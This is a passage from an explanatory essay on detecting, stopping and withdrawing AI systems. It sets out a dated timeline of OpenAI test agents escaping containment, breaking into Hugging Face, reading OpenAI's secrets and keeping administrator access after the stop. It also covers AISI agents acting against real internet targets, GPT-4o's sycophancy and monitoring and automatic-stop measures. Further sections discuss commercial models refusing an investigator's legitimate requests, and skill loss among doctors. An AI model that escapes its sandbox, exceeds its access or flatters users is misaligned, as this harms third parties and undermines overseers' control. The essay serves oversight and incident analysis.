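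Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. The firm built up about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes. At that average rate, it would have passed $2 million in about a second. No person can decide to stop trading that quickly, but Knight's managers could have decided months earlier to let the limit stop it automatically. They already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group. An automatic limit will sometimes stop a system that is working properly, so a firm has to decide how many false alarms to accept.

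### How long did OpenAI take to stop its agents?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part. METR did not examine how OpenAI responded, so the evidence on the response comes mainly from OpenAI's own technical report. All times are in UTC.

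| Date | Detection and response |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff trace to a hacking test. The on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After a server fails, staff find that agents have taken control of it. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes hacking tests after fixing the faults it has found. |
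| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain confidential data from a Hugging Face server. |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Agents take their last recorded action against Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who is responsible. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected. |
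| 19 July, 12:03 | Another alert reaches OpenAI. |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face. |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of research models involved. |

Published accounts differ on two of these dates. Hugging Face's technical report dates the attack from 9 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), whereas OpenAI and METR date the attack on Hugging Face from 11 July. The earlier date includes the agents' preparation outside Hugging Face's systems. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* places 3,779 of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions on 9 July, when the agents were still preparing. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives about four and a half days for the whole campaign and two and a half inside Hugging Face.

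The other disagreement is about the date of OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in early August. OpenAI's later written report gives 17 July and is probably more reliable because the company had investigated for longer by then.

OpenAI received the alert that led it to act about eight days and seven hours after Hugging Face's data was first stolen, and began stopping the tests five and a half hours later. Detection took 97% of that time. When OpenAI began stopping the tests, the attack on Hugging Face had already been over for six days. It had wound down without any decision by OpenAI, as many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off network access.

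The five and a half hours still mattered, because on 19 July other agents were attacking OpenAI itself. Less than three hours after the alert, they read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of the company's stores. They had regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind, although they were running on a different model. Stopping the tests didn't immediately remove their access. One administrator account, which an agent had created that afternoon, remained until staff deleted it more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs.

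OpenAI had two earlier chances. If the on-call staff had stopped the test on 27 June, the company would have had two weeks to investigate before the theft. They had the authority to recommend a stop but apparently lacked the information to see why it was necessary. On 7 July, two days after discovering that agents had taken over a server, the company restarted the tests. It had repaired the faults it knew about, but within about a day the agents got out through another. Repairing the server also couldn't change what a model had already learned while training with access to it.

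OpenAI plans to end a test automatically if staff don't respond to an alert within a short time, and to build a tool that can stop tests across the company. It will also specify who may decide to pause or shut down a system. With a ten-minute limit, for example, a missed alert could no longer delay a stop for hours. But an automatic stop would not have helped on 27 June, when someone responded and said the test could continue. To address such cases, OpenAI is writing rules on which behaviour staff must report to more senior people. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company is judging the monitor on an attack it has already studied in detail.

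### Stops that worked

OpenAI handled a simpler case well in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, and began a full rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours.

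The rollback worked because the previous version was available and had been serving the same users only days before. Detection was again the weak point. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because the results of its standard tests and a trial with users looked good. The rollback couldn't undo anything people had already done on the model's advice.

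Britain's AI Security Institute had to stop its own tests in July 2026. It had run a hacking exercise 122 times between 25 and 28 July, and in 10 of those runs agents acted against real targets on the internet, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. But *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that some agents may have been active for up to three days before that, because the institute's monitoring was not built to watch runs live.

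The institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests and published three conditions for resuming them. AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists them:

- tighter controls on agents' access to the internet
- monitoring in real time while a test runs
- a reassessment of how it designs the tests and the environments they run in

On 1 October, about two months after the incident, the institute reported that it had made all three changes and could resume most, but not all, of its testing because it still had work to do on security. The conditions made the pause much more useful than OpenAI's two-day interruption, because they covered how the institute ran its tests as well as the particular faults that agents had used. The institute also has no product to sell, although a long pause would leave the government knowing less about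 new models.

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models for several weeks after similar incidents. It resumed them in August with a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. Stopping a test before a person reviews the alert is sensible because a false alarm means little more than rerunning the test. Dey's *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* reported that some of the company's riskier training exercises stayed on hold until people could review them or the company had updated its systems.

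### Why dependence makes withdrawal harder

All of these stops interrupted a test or reversed a recent change. Withdrawing a system is harder once people have organised their work or lives around it, as the Pentagon found when it removed Claude.

Users can quickly become attached to a model, as they did with GPT-4o. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested. Some had built routines around GPT-4o, and others treated it as a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying customers. The company retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day.

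Few people objected when OpenAI reversed the April update, because they had used it for only a few days. By August, users had had GPT-4o for 15 months. The protests over its retirement show that a small, committed group can delay a withdrawal by six months even when a newer model is available. They don't prove that OpenAI was wrong to retire the model, or that users were irrational to want to keep something they valued. If OpenAI had needed to withdraw GPT-4o urgently for safety reasons, it would have had to overrule the people most attached to it.

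Dependence can also reduce people's ability to work without AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined this at four Polish centres that introduced software to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. For examinations performed without AI, the study compared the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after.

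| Examinations | Patients | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

The detection rate without the software fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex. One explanation is that doctors who had got used to the software pointing out growths searched less carefully when it was off.

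The study can't establish that explanation because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to be exposed to AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382. Busier or more tired doctors might have found fewer growths whether or not they had used AI. Three months is also a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill, and all 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They may instead have changed their habits, which would be easier to reverse.

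If the effect is real, it could mislead a hospital that is considering withdrawal. After the centres adopted the software, their doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used it and 22.4% when they didn't. This difference could be due to chance, but a manager who took it at face value would keep the software. She might not notice that the rate was 28.4% before the centres adopted it. A hospital therefore needs to measure how well its doctors work unaided before it introduces AI, because it can't make that measurement afterwards.

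### Can practice keep the choice open?

An organisation can try to avoid this trap by regularly working without the system. This may take little staff time. If AI saves an office 20% of its staff's time and the office works without it on one working day in 20, the office loses 20% of staff time on 5% of its days, or 1% overall.

But the Polish study suggests that practising without AI may not be enough to maintain people's skills. After AI was introduced, doctors there still performed 47% of their examinations without it, far more than an office would in a drill. Their unaided detection fell anyway, and if AI caused the fall, regular unaided work did not prevent it. An organisation should therefore check the quality of work on days without AI and retrain people if it drops, because scheduling the days alone could give managers false confidence.

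Drills also carry risks. In October 2011 Knight Capital used test data in a weekend disaster drill, and one of its trading desks was still using that data to quote prices on Monday. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC found that Knight fixed that problem but did not look more broadly at how it would prevent or stop faulty orders. A broader review might have prevented a loss 60 times as large ten months later.

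The fallback also has to work in an emergency. When Hugging Face began investigating the July break-in, it asked commercial AI models to analyse the attackers' commands. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what would usually take days. It advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need one. A rehearsal with harmless examples might have missed the problem, since the safeguards reacted to real attack code.

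A useful drill for a self-modifying system would cover all four actions. The operator would stop the agent, revoke its credentials, restore an earlier version and run today's tests on it, then have staff do the work for a day without any version. Someone should time each step, because the formula for harm uses those times. If the benefits office finds that its staff can no longer decide a day's claims by themselves, it has in practice lost the option to withdraw the system, but it has learned this while it can still turn the system back on.
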